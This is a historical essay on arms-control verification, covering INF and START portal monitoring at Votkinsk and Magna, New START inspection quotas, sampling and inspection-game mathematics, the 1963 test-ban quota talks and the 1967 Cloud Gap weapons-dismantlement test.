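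The treaty also linked the two posts. If, after the treaty's second year, neither party assembled a look-alike missile for 12 consecutive months, both lost the right to monitor until such assembly resumed. Only the Soviet Union was assembling one, so the Soviet inspectors' right to stay at Magna, Utah, and the Americans' right to stay at Votkinsk both depended on work at Votkinsk rather than at Magna.

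The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988. The Americans began patrolling Votkinsk's 4.7-kilometre perimeter on their first day, while the Soviets waited until 5 July out of respect for the Independence Day holiday. At Magna, Hercules had put a double fence nine feet high and two miles long around 185 acres of a working rocket-motor plant, which 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Soviet inspectors checked the larger loads with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. They were looking for anything as big as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. (The two sides lowered the length to 3.25 metres in December 1989.)

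The American post was much more elaborate. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by the summer of 1989 it had 28 television cameras, compared with four at the Soviet post, and an infrared scanner that fed the outside dimensions of trucks and railcars into a computer. Contractors from the Hughes company filled up to 23 of its 30 places. The Soviets had the same right to install an imaging system but chose not to, and the Americans did not install the scales they were allowed. Each side installed what it needed, since the Soviets could rule out a Pershing stage with a tape measure, while the Americans had to see inside a canister.

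### Comparing treatment at the two sites

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, reciprocity complicated portal monitoring more than any other kind of INF inspection, because anything the hosts did at one plant affected what happened at the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently brought up the treatment of their own inspectors at Magna. When they were home, Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell, who took turns commanding the American post, often flew to Utah to see for themselves. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, also published by the Federation, records that American officials followed two principles in answering Soviet questions, which were to keep to the treaty and to treat the Soviets at Magna as the Soviets treated the Americans at Votkinsk.

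Housing shows how this worked, since a host that fell behind at one site could expect complaints at the other. Each host was to build permanent homes for the other side's inspectors within a year, and the inspecting side was to pay for them. The Americans offered two sites, and the Soviets chose the one in the suburb of West Jordan, where they paid $1.6 million for apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Soviet inspectors moved in on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans moved into new dormitories beside the Votkinsk plant.

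But reciprocity could not make living conditions equal, because Votkinsk was a closed Soviet city and Magna was a suburb of Salt Lake City. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the American team in 1991, described 30 people living on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound, and in her experience the Soviets refused about as often as they agreed. The Soviet inspectors in Utah also had escorts and could not visit private homes, but they received so many invitations to speak at clubs and attend local events that their team chief had to choose among them. In the official history, the leverage consists of comparisons and complaints, and it probably worked best on problems that a local host could fix, such as building schedules.

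### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The United States did not consider its monitoring fully operational until it could scan the missiles leaving Votkinsk. Its machine, CargoScan, measured a missile's second stage with X-rays while a cable pulled the railcar through a shed. The two governments took a year and a half to agree on the details, and signed a Memorandum of Agreement on 21 December 1989. American technicians installed the X-ray source the following month. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, recounts that by then Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were using the delay to argue that nobody could verify such agreements.

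In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Roy Peterson, the American site commander, replied that the treaty and the new memorandum authorised the system. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported a more basic worry, that the machine might photograph more of the missile than it needed to establish its size. This worry was reasonable, because the SS-25 was a current weapon that the treaty did not limit, and the United States was entitled to know only that it was not an SS-20.

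On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviets would not move it into the scanner because they had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready for use. The two sides agreed to park the railcar in a climate-controlled building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly for more than a week. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking it away and would send out more railcars without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights, and asked them to open the canister under the rule that allowed eight openings a year. The Soviets opened it, and two more missiles left later that day after inspectors had checked the railcars by hand.

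The newspaper's account mentions a delay of at least a day, which is compatible with nine, but dates the memorandum on the machine more than a year earlier. The reporter may have meant a December 1988 agreed statement on inspection procedures at Votkinsk, which the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]* (1987) lists.

Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the system within the terms of the memorandum. By the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars. The history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists does not describe the changes in detail, and it is an American account, so the Soviet case may have been stronger than it appears there. The outcome still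 fits the bargaining model well, because a machine that both sides had adjusted could give the Americans the two dimensions they needed from one stage while protecting the rest of the missile, as the Soviets needed.

Reciprocal access seems to have done little to bring about the settlement. The Soviets had no scanner at Magna that the United States could switch off. The United States could have obstructed Soviet patrols or measurements there, but this would have risked its own access to Votkinsk, which mattered more to it. The pressure to settle came from START, which the two governments hoped to sign that year. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, Baker's personal intervention reflected a fear that conservative critics would use the quarrel to attack the treaty.

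### What each side learned

The Americans learned that the missiles leaving Votkinsk were SS-25s and could count them, which was useful in itself because START was going to limit intercontinental missiles. The Soviets learned that Magna was no longer shipping Pershing motors. They could have been fairly confident of that without inspecting Magna, since production had ended a year before they arrived and the United States destroyed its last Pershing II in May 1991. An American official who wanted to restart production in secret would also have been very unlikely to choose the one plant with Soviet inspectors at the gate.

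The Soviet Union could also have built SS-20s in secret at some other factory, so inspecting Votkinsk proved less than it might seem to. But the steady stream of legal missiles leaving Votkinsk would have been excellent cover for banned ones, and no American plant offered anything similar. The Soviets also exposed a current strategic programme, while the Americans mainly exposed a finished one. Magna still made other rocket motors, however, and Soviet inspectors examined large products as they left the plant. They may have learned something about the size and pace of that work, though there is no sign that it was worth much to them.

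The post at Magna was close to symbolic as a means of detecting violations, but it was worth more politically. Magna was the only American defence plant that ever had Soviet inspectors permanently at its gates, and the agency had to train the staff of a private company in security before the inspectors came. General Roland Lajoie, the agency's director, promised reporters that escorts would see that the visitors "do what they have to, but no more". Soviet leaders could point to Utah when anyone at home objected to Americans at Votkinsk, and Soviet officials had a standard for judging how the Americans behaved as hosts. It is impossible to know whether Moscow would have accepted the Votkinsk post without Magna, but what happened after Magna closed gives some indication.

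### Pavlograd and Promontory

START I extended portal monitoring to intercontinental missiles at two plants in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the Americans began START monitoring in January 1995 at Votkinsk, alongside their INF work, and at Pavlograd in Ukraine. Ukraine and the United States ended the operation at Pavlograd, where the Soviet Union had assembled SS-24 missiles, on 31 May of that year. At Votkinsk, inspectors measured each canister and recorded a unique identifier on each missile, but START did not permit X-ray imaging.

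The American plant was Thiokol's factory at Promontory, Utah, which assembled the Peacekeeper, an intercontinental missile. Russia never set up a post there. The United States notified Russia that Peacekeeper production had ended, and Russia's right to monitor the plant lapsed a year later, on 27 April 2001. On 31 May, all inspection rights under the INF Treaty expired and the Russians left Magna.

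Watching America's *"Bulava" Was Left Unsupervised* (2009), a translated Russian article, gives a different account of the departure, in which the United States asked Russian inspectors to leave Utah after Peacekeeper production stopped. But the inspectors who left had been at Magna under the INF Treaty, not START.

Under the INF Treaty's 12-month clause, a halt in production would have ended both sides' monitoring rights together. START tied each post to what its own plant was assembling, so Russia lost its right when the Americans stopped building Peacekeepers, while the Americans kept theirs because Russia was still building missiles. For more than eight years, Americans monitored Votkinsk while Russia had no monitors at any American plant.

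Russia refused to renew the arrangement. The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported in December 2009 that Moscow insisted on no foreign monitors on its territory under the next treaty. Experts told AFP (2009) that Moscow saw the old provisions as asymmetrical and concessions by a weak Soviet Union. The Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December, the day before START expired. New START had no portal monitoring. When a limited item left a factory, the parties only had to notify each other within 48 hours, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

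This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a counterpart in Utah had helped make Votkinsk acceptable. Russia was also in a stronger position than in 1987, and Washington may not have fought hard to keep the post. Congressional officials told The Washington Times (2009) that the Obama administration felt bound by a deal its predecessor had made to close the post. Paula DeSutter, who had handled verification in the Bush administration, replied that she had sent Moscow only a proposal, which the new team could have changed.

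### Missiles outside the inspected sites

Inspectors at a factory gate can report only on what passes through it while they are there. In March 1990, during the CargoScan dispute, it emerged that East Germany secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type the treaty banned. Moscow replied that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, so they were no longer Soviet missiles and it did not have to destroy them. Votkinsk had once assembled SS-23s, but by Moscow's account these missiles had changed hands before American inspectors arrived there.

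The dispute that ended the INF Treaty concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the American case. Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had begun developing the missile in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. By his account, Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. The American case was that these tests together let Russia develop a banned missile, though each could pass as legal. Russia denied this throughout and put the missile's maximum range at less than 480 kilometres.

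The case can be a poor guide to how well the INF inspections worked, because they ended in 2001, before the alleged programme began. Inspectors might have missed the programme even if the inspections had continued. Quota teams could visit only sites on the parties' lists, and the equipment at Votkinsk was there to find ballistic missiles. The American accusation rested on intelligence about flight tests, which inspectors could not have obtained by counting missiles at a declared base.

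In January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats proposed a new exchange in which Russia would display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, and the United States would demonstrate that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. Washington rejected it and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. When Russia showed the canister to foreign attachés and reporters later that month, American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary canister could not show the missile's range. At Votkinsk, a difference of 20 centimetres had separated a legal missile from a banned one, but the two governments had no such measurement to agree on for the 9M729. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

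## Dividing inspections when one side has more sites

Inspectors stayed all year at the gates of one plant on each side, Votkinsk and Magna. Neither state could have done that at every base and depot on its rival's list, so the treaties provided a quota of short visits for those sites. These visits are a sample, and how much inspectors can learn from them depends partly on how many sites there are. When one state has many more sites than the other, negotiators can give both the same number of visits, tie the number to what each side owns, or bargain over a figure.

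### What ten visits can find

Suppose that a state has declared N sites and is breaking the treaty at k of them. Inspectors visit n sites, chosen at random, and always recognise a violation when they reach one. The probability that they find at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of n sites that contain no violation, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of finding something.

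Ten visits have a 50% chance of detecting a violation at one site if the state has 20 sites, but only a 10% chance if it has 100. If a tenth of the sites are in violation (two of the 20, or ten of the 100), the chances are about 76% and 67%. Even in a state with thousands of sites, ten visits would detect cheating at a tenth of them about 65% of the time. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is nearly as informative in a large country as in a small one.

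Equal quotas therefore give similar assurance about the proportion of sites in violation, but very unequal assurance about a single site. In the state with 100 sites, making 13 visits instead of ten would raise the chance of detection from 67% to 77%. Inspectors would need 50 visits there to have an even chance of finding a single bad site.

Which figure matters more depends on how a state would cheat. Military planners usually worry about how many extra weapons a rival has, regardless of their share of its forces. If a useful violation required ten sites in either country, the smaller state would have to cheat at half its bases, and ten visits would almost certainly expose it. With the same number of visits, the larger state would have about a one-in-three chance of going undetected for a year.

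Repeated inspections help if the violation stays where it is. Over five years, with a new random choice of sites each year, inspectors would have a 97% chance of finding one bad site among 20 and a 41% chance among 100. The real chances are lower because inspectors can miss things and the host has some hours to hide evidence before they arrive. If inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, the chance of exposing a single bad site in a given year falls by half.

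### When the host knows the inspectors' habits

The formula assumes the violations are already in place, but a government planning to cheat would first study where inspectors go. If inspectors always visited the ten largest of 20 bases, the government would use one of the others and avoid inspection. Choosing ten at random prevents this, because every base then has the same 50% chance of being inspected. The government would then do best to use as few sites as possible. So if one site is large enough for its purpose, inspectors should plan around the chance of finding a single site.

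Timing is harder. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed it in 1962 in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In his game, the host has t occasions on which it could cheat, and the inspector has v visits, fewer than the number of occasions. The host may cheat once at most. On each occasion, the inspector decides whether to use a visit while the host decides whether to cheat, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. A visit on the right occasion always catches the host. The host scores 1 for cheating undetected, −1 for getting caught and 0 for complying throughout. If both sides play as well as possible, the host's average score is

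C(t − 1, v) / [C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, v)]

The simplest case has two occasions and one visit. If the inspector always visits on the same occasion, the host can safely cheat on the other. The inspector's best plan is to visit on the first occasion one time in three and otherwise save the visit for the second, which limits the host's average score to one third. The inspector waits more often than not because an unused visit still deters cheating, while the host can cheat safely once the visit has been used.

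American negotiators faced this problem in January 1963, while discussing a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, objected to a Soviet offer of three inspections a year. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, he said the United States would have to save one inspection almost until the end of the year, leaving two for all the months before.

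*Inspection Games* (2002), a survey by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, discusses what an inspector gains by announcing a plan. When both sides choose in secret, a host playing its best strategy still cheats some of the time. If the inspector can publicly commit to inspection probabilities without giving the dates, it can set those probabilities just high enough that the host does better to comply. This works only if the host believes the announcement, and a rival government has no obvious way to prove that it is choosing at random.

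### Equal quotas under New START

New START gave each side 18 inspections a year, regardless of how many sites or weapons the other had. As the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) explains, ten were Type One inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed ones. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections of four types. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the reduction did little to weaken verification, because a Type One inspection served the purposes of two earlier types and Russia had far fewer facilities left to inspect.

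In a Type One inspection at a missile or submarine base, the host declared how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) notes that the United States could check up to ten missiles a year this way, and that the risk of exposure could discourage Russia from making false declarations.

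Ten missiles a year were a small sample for either side. In March 2020 Russia had 485 deployed missiles and bombers and the United States had 655, according to Topychkanov, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*. If we ignore the bombers and assume that inspectors chose at random, their annual chance of finding a single missile with more warheads than declared was about 2% in Russia and 1.5% in the United States. If a tenth of the missiles were overloaded in this way, the chance of finding at least one was about 65% in both countries. The equal quota thus gave the two sides nearly the same assurance about widespread cheating, even though the United States had 170 more missiles and bombers. Both sides probably cared most about widespread cheating, since overloading a few missiles could not have put a state far above the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

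Small violations were harder to rule out. In its report covering 2024, when Russia was no longer admitting inspectors or sharing data, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. In a hypothetical case where Russia had put extra warheads on 15 of 500 missiles, ten random checks would have had only about a one in four chance of finding at least one of them. Losing the twice-yearly declarations and the notifications of missile movements may have mattered as much as losing the inspections.

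Both countries used their full quotas until the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) counts 328 inspections from February 2011 to April 2020, four of them in 2020. The treaty allowed the two sides a combined 36 a year, or 324 over the nine full treaty years to February 2020, so they could have reached that total only by using every inspection allowed in those years. Each side carried out two inspections in 2020 before the pandemic, and the Federation's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) found the total still at 328 a year later.

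They also kept some visits in reserve, in line with the best strategy in Dresher's game. The State Department table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows where inspections stood in October 2012, about four months before that treaty year ended.

| | Type One used (of 10) | Type Two used (of 8) | Visits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Russia | 7 | 5 | 6 |

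The timing was sometimes predictable, however. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American side in the New START negotiations, told reporters in 2012 that the two countries had often carried out inspections within days of each other. She said, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the Americans would announce a visit a day or so after the Russians announced theirs. Russia could therefore expect an American team soon after sending its own, but it still did not know which base the team would choose.

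Equal quotas are easy to write into a treaty and to defend at home, since neither government has to explain why it receives more inspections than it conducts. But they are designed for two parties. When the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine all had sites covered by the INF Treaty and START I, and the four had to agree among themselves how to divide the inspections of American sites.

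### Quotas scaled to holdings

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, tied the number of inspections each state had to accept to the forces it held. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each state listed its "objects of verification", mostly military units and depots that held such equipment. Once the reductions were complete, the number of inspections it had to accept each year was 15% of the number of objects on its list.

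Scaling quotas to the number of sites reverses the pattern that equal quotas produce. The table applies both rules to the two invented states used above, which have 20 and 100 sites.

| Rule | Visits accepted | Chance of finding one bad site | Chance if a tenth of sites are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quota, 20 sites | 10 | 50% | 76% |
| Equal quota, 100 sites | 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 15% quota, 20 sites | 3 | 15% | 28% |
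| 15% quota, 100 sites | 15 | 15% | 82% |

Under the 15% rule, inspectors are equally likely to find a single bad site in either country. The rule also gives nearly equal protection against any small fixed number of bad sites. If each country has two, the chance of finding at least one is about 28% in both, whereas equal quotas give 76% in the smaller country and 19% in the larger. But cheating at a tenth of all sites is much easier to detect in the larger country under the 15% rule, because it involves ten sites there and only two in the smaller country. Neither rule gives equal assurance about both a fixed number of bad sites and a fixed proportion of them.

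The larger state also has less to gain from a scaled quota. In this example it receives 15 teams a year and sends out three, although both states accepted the same percentage. Gottemoeller, in her foreword to Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, writes that arms control regimes must be "completely reciprocal" before all parties will agree to them. Applying the same percentage to both states is a reciprocal rule, but a legislature that counts foreign inspectors may not see it that way.

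Scaling inspections to the number of sites was easier to accept in Europe because the treaty set equal ceilings for the two alliances, and the large differences were between members of the same alliance. Luxembourg and West Germany could hardly have accepted the same number of visits, but as allies, neither had to worry that the other was getting a better deal.

A scaled quota also gives states a reason to declare fewer sites. If a state moves the equipment from ten depots into five, it halves the number of visits it must accept without giving up any tanks. The European treaty reduced this problem by counting units instead of places, so that a base with three regiments counted as three.

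The INF Treaty combined the two approaches. Baseline and closeout inspections covered every listed site, while each side had the same number of quota visits. This division was sensible because inspectors could not confirm a whole list by sampling, and the quota visits served mainly as a deterrent.

### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the two sides had no list of sites on which to base a quota. They expected to detect underground explosions by their seismic waves, but earthquakes produce similar waves, so some events would remain unidentified. Inspectors would have to go to the site of such an event and look for radioactive debris, drilling if necessary. The number of inspections that might be needed therefore depended on how many earthquakes there were and how well seismologists could identify them.

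At first the Western powers wanted to inspect every suspicious event, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how a quota emerged as a compromise. In February 1960 the United States proposed inspecting a share of unidentified events, probably 30%, which it thought would be enough to deter cheating. Its experts expected this to mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and it offered the same number in the United States and Britain together. The United States thus based the quota on the number of Soviet earthquakes but applied it equally to both sides. The Soviet Union held that the number should be a political decision and offered three.

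The American figure then fell as the science improved. Estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936, and better data cut the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. By August 1962 American experts expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above that size. The 30% rule would have given a quota of three to five for these events, close to the Soviet offer. But by then the United States had dropped its proposal to exempt events below magnitude 4.75. It had some reason to ask for more inspections, because smaller tests would have been harder to tell from earthquakes.

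A misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 believing that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had said the United States might accept two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. In Dean's own account, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, asked whether the Americans could accept "two or three". Khrushchev may have believed he was meeting an American figure when he offered two or three himself, but Kennedy had hoped he would go higher.

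When the two sides met in New York in January 1963, the Soviet representative, Nikolai Fedorenko, asked how the quota would change with the number and position of automatic seismic stations. Foster said that better data would reduce the number of unidentified events, and so the number of inspections, but he doubted that there was an exact relationship and said that political judgements also played a part. Fedorenko replied that the earlier American figures must have had no foundation, since the United States had already halved them. This was a little unfair, because new evidence was a good reason to revise the figures, but Foster had no formula for calculating a particular number.

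By April 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections and the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay that applies the dispute to limits on AI, Daley (2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept. That is right about the 1963 numbers, although the original American figure of twenty came from a calculation based on poor data.

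Allowing seven inspections a year instead of three would have made a real difference to the risk of cheating. Suppose there were twelve unidentified events in a year, and the Soviet Union could disguise one test as any of them. If American inspectors chose at random in advance, they would have a 25% chance of reaching the test with three visits and a 58% chance with seven. At 25%, a secret test would have been worth the risk unless the Soviet government thought getting caught was more than three times as bad as an undetected test was good. At 58%, thinking it about 0.7 times as bad would have been enough to deter the test. In Dresher's game with twelve occasions, the host's average score is 0.55 with three visits and 0.10 with seven. Neither calculation can settle the political question.

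The two sides had to agree on more than the number of visits. In 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed letting inspectors search 200 square kilometres around an event's estimated position and excluding any event deeper than 60 kilometres. In December 1961 the United States exploded a nuclear device in a salt dome in New Mexico. Richards and Zavales report that the explosion lay outside the 200 square kilometres around its estimated position, and that seismologists put its depth at about 130 kilometres when it was about 350 metres. The Soviet rules would have prevented an inspection, whatever the quota. By 1963 the Americans wanted an area of 700 to 800 square kilometres, and Foster told the Soviets that it would be futile to agree on a quota if other rules could block the inspections.

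Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried to resolve the dispute over numbers. Their joint letter to Khrushchev, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), took up a suggestion from the neutral countries at the talks to agree on a total for several years and let each side draw on it as needed. A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. This would have split the difference between the two sides and eased Foster's timing problem. Under an annual quota, the inspecting party has to keep a visit in reserve every December, but under a seven-year total it runs short only towards the end of the seven years.

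Khrushchev did not accept. He had told Kennedy in January that he thought inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three visits only for the sake of an agreement. In the summer the two sides settled for the partial ban, which left underground tests legal. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. In 1959 an American seismologist had told Congress to expect 100 to 500 Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year that experts could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the number at approximately zero, so three inspections would have been more than enough, at least for tests of that size.

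### Sites that nobody has declared

All of these quotas except the test-ban one applied to sites that a state had itself declared. In the formula, N is the number of declared sites, so an undeclared site has no chance of selection however large n is. A larger quota would even encourage a state that intended to cheat to do so at an undeclared site.

Inspections of declared sites can still make hidden ones harder to run. If a treaty allows missiles only at listed places, a satellite photograph of one elsewhere is evidence of a violation, even without a count of the whole force. A state that keeps missiles off the list also has to supply, guard and repair them without using bases that foreign inspectors may visit. The other side must still use national technical means to find the hidden site.

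Suspect-site inspections, a form of challenge inspection, are meant to deal with this gap. Choosing the sites at random is of little use. Suppose a country has 1,000 undeclared buildings large enough to hold a missile, and one of them does. Two random visits have a 0.2% chance of finding it. If intelligence narrows the search to five buildings, including the right one, two visits have a 40% chance. The right to inspect is therefore much more useful to a state with good satellites and informants. But that state may hesitate to use it, because its choice of building can reveal what it knows and how it found out.

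START I's suspect-site inspections were meant to confirm that plants were not secretly assembling mobile missiles, but inspectors could visit only plants on an agreed list, and each visit counted against the same annual quota as routine checks of declared data. A party could request a special visit to any other place that worried it, but the other party could refuse. The suspect-site inspections therefore covered some plants that made no declared mobile missiles, but not a factory whose existence one side had concealed. The other party might have learned something from a refusal, although a state could also refuse in order to protect an unrelated secret.

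The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, went much further by allowing any member to ask the convention's inspectors to visit any place in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, although it can use managed access to protect secrets. In the convention's first 25 years, no member asked for such an inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, but governments were evidently reluctant to make a request, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a request in return.

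The test-ban inspections discussed in 1963 would have had the same reach, since inspectors would have gone wherever a suspicious event occurred. Khrushchev wanted to confine them to earthquake zones. Kennedy answered that an unexplained tremor in a region without earthquakes would be the most suspicious, and that each side should be able to use part of its quota in such regions. He acknowledged that such an event might coincide with "a highly sensitive defense installation" and said the two governments could work out some arrangement, but he did not propose one.

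## When one side's site holds more secrets

Kennedy could postpone the question of sensitive installations because test-ban inspectors would seldom have gone near one. Inspectors confirming that a rival is dismantling nuclear warheads cannot avoid such places. They need evidence that the object in front of them is a warhead, and most of that evidence is secret. The United States tested how difficult this was in a 1967 exercise, with American officers acting as the inspectors, and faced the same problem in talks with Russia in 1994 and 1995.

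### The 1967 field test

The test grew out of an American offer to transfer 60 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40. Both countries would obtain the uranium by destroying weapons while inspectors watched. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes the test. From June to October 1967, teams of two or four officers followed 40 real weapons, all due for retirement, and 32 fakes through four plants in Texas, Colorado, Kentucky and Tennessee. The officers had to decide which were real. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the plants, listed every secret that came into view. The plants did not try to hide anything, because the agency wanted to know how much inspectors would learn.

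The teams worked at four levels of access, each of which included the ones below it.

| What inspectors could do | Secrets exposed | Correct, all objects | Correct, real weapons | Correct, fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine and measure the outside | 34 | 48% | 85% | 3% |
| Look through access doors, use a Geiger counter | 41 | 68% | 90% | 40% |
| Use a neutron counter and a gamma-ray spectrometer | 60 | 75% | 92% | 53% |
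| Study X-ray images | 112 | 80% | 95% | 62% |

Calling every object real would have been right 56% of the time, and the teams at the lowest level did worse than that. The scores for fakes depend partly on the design of the test. Teams had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for doubting it, and the designers built the fakes to pass at particular levels, expecting teams to catch none, a quarter, half and three-quarters of them. The pattern is still informative, because X-rays exposed 52 more secrets but raised the share of correct answers by only five percentage points.

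Nobody tested complete access in the field. In a later exercise on paper, five teams of laboratory specialists received full information about each object's disassembly and identified every object correctly. Some were still only 99% sure that the real weapons would explode with full force. Another panel scored how much the new information at each level of access would be worth to a foreign state. The average score was 9 for the outside of the weapons, 97 for the X-rays and 445 for full disassembly, although a few very high scores raised the last figure.

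Inspectors also learned secrets from unexpected sources. They could work out the frequency of a bomb's fuzing radar by measuring the antenna on its casing. Empty shipping containers, not secret themselves, revealed the dimensions of the weapons' nuclear cores. One team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material from a workroom that staff had already cleaned, and analyzing it revealed another secret. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a staff memorandum written a month after the test, reports that even a portable Geiger counter revealed "extremely sensitive weapon design information".

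The commission's staff had doubted from the start that the test was worth holding. They argued that, under the American offer, it did not matter whether the weapons were real as long as the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium were transferred. That argument is good for a treaty that limits material but fails for one that limits warheads, because a state with spare uranium could hand that over and keep its weapons.

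Even checking the material proved difficult. Inspectors analysed samples in laboratories that the host controlled, and the host's technicians interfered with 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors detected seven of these, mostly because doctored equipment broke down or a technician made a mistake. One technician, who did not know about the deception, mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of the instrument overnight. A final team of three professional laboratory scientists detected nothing. Specialists thought that a host could overstate the amount of uranium-235 by about 5% without discovery, so a 60-tonne transfer could be nearly three tonnes short. Weighing was too imprecise to replace sample analysis. One team's figures for a batch of weapons were out by 800 pounds, which was about 3% of the batch's weight but 93% of the weight of its nuclear material.

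The agency recommended a special dismantling plant that had universal tools and did no production work, and a laboratory under the inspectors' complete control. A host could protect most of its secrets in such a plant, but only by limiting inspectors to the level of access at which they had identified 3% of the fakes.

The test involved only American plants and American inspectors, so it could not show how much secret information an inspection of a Soviet plant would have revealed. The Soviet Union rejected the offer. In testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Military Implications of START I and START II* (1992), the physicist Frank von Hippel said Moscow had seen such proposals as excuses for spying and attempts to lock it into having fewer weapons.

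### Mutual reciprocal inspections

In March 1994 Hazel O'Leary, the American energy secretary, and Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, announced that by the end of the year their countries would inspect each other's facilities for storing plutonium from dismantled weapons. Officials called the scheme "mutual reciprocal inspections". *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium in the United States* (Bunn and Holdren, 1997) notes that the name seems redundant. The inspections were meant to confirm how much material each side had removed from weapons, and so to give some assurance that both were dismantling them.

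Both countries stored much of this plutonium as pits, the nuclear cores of warheads. A pit's mass, shape and composition can all be secret, so inspectors could not open the containers. *Progress Toward Mutual Reciprocal Inspections of Fissile Materials from Dismantled Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Gosnell, 1995) describes the alternative. Johnson worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and Gosnell at Livermore, so they give an American account, but they are frank about the limits that American secrecy imposed.

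Russian experts visited the Rocky Flats plant near Denver in July 1994. After walking through a storage area, they watched the Americans make two measurements on a closed container that held a pit. The first detected gamma rays with energies near 400 kiloelectronvolts, which are characteristic of plutonium-239, the main ingredient of a pit. The instrument analysed the readings internally and displayed only the result. The second detected neutrons and showed only that there were more than about 100 grams of plutonium would emit. The Americans treated the actual count as sensitive because it would have helped the visitors estimate how much plutonium the pit contained.

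The Americans made the return visit to the Siberian Chemical Combine at Seversk in August. The Russian demonstration was similar, except that the Russian instrument displayed its neutron count, which Russian rules evidently allowed. By mid-1995, according to Johnson and Gosnell, it still appeared that American rules would not have permitted the same measurement on an American pit. Using the same instrument in the same way at both sites would therefore have revealed information that the United States considered secret but Russia did not.

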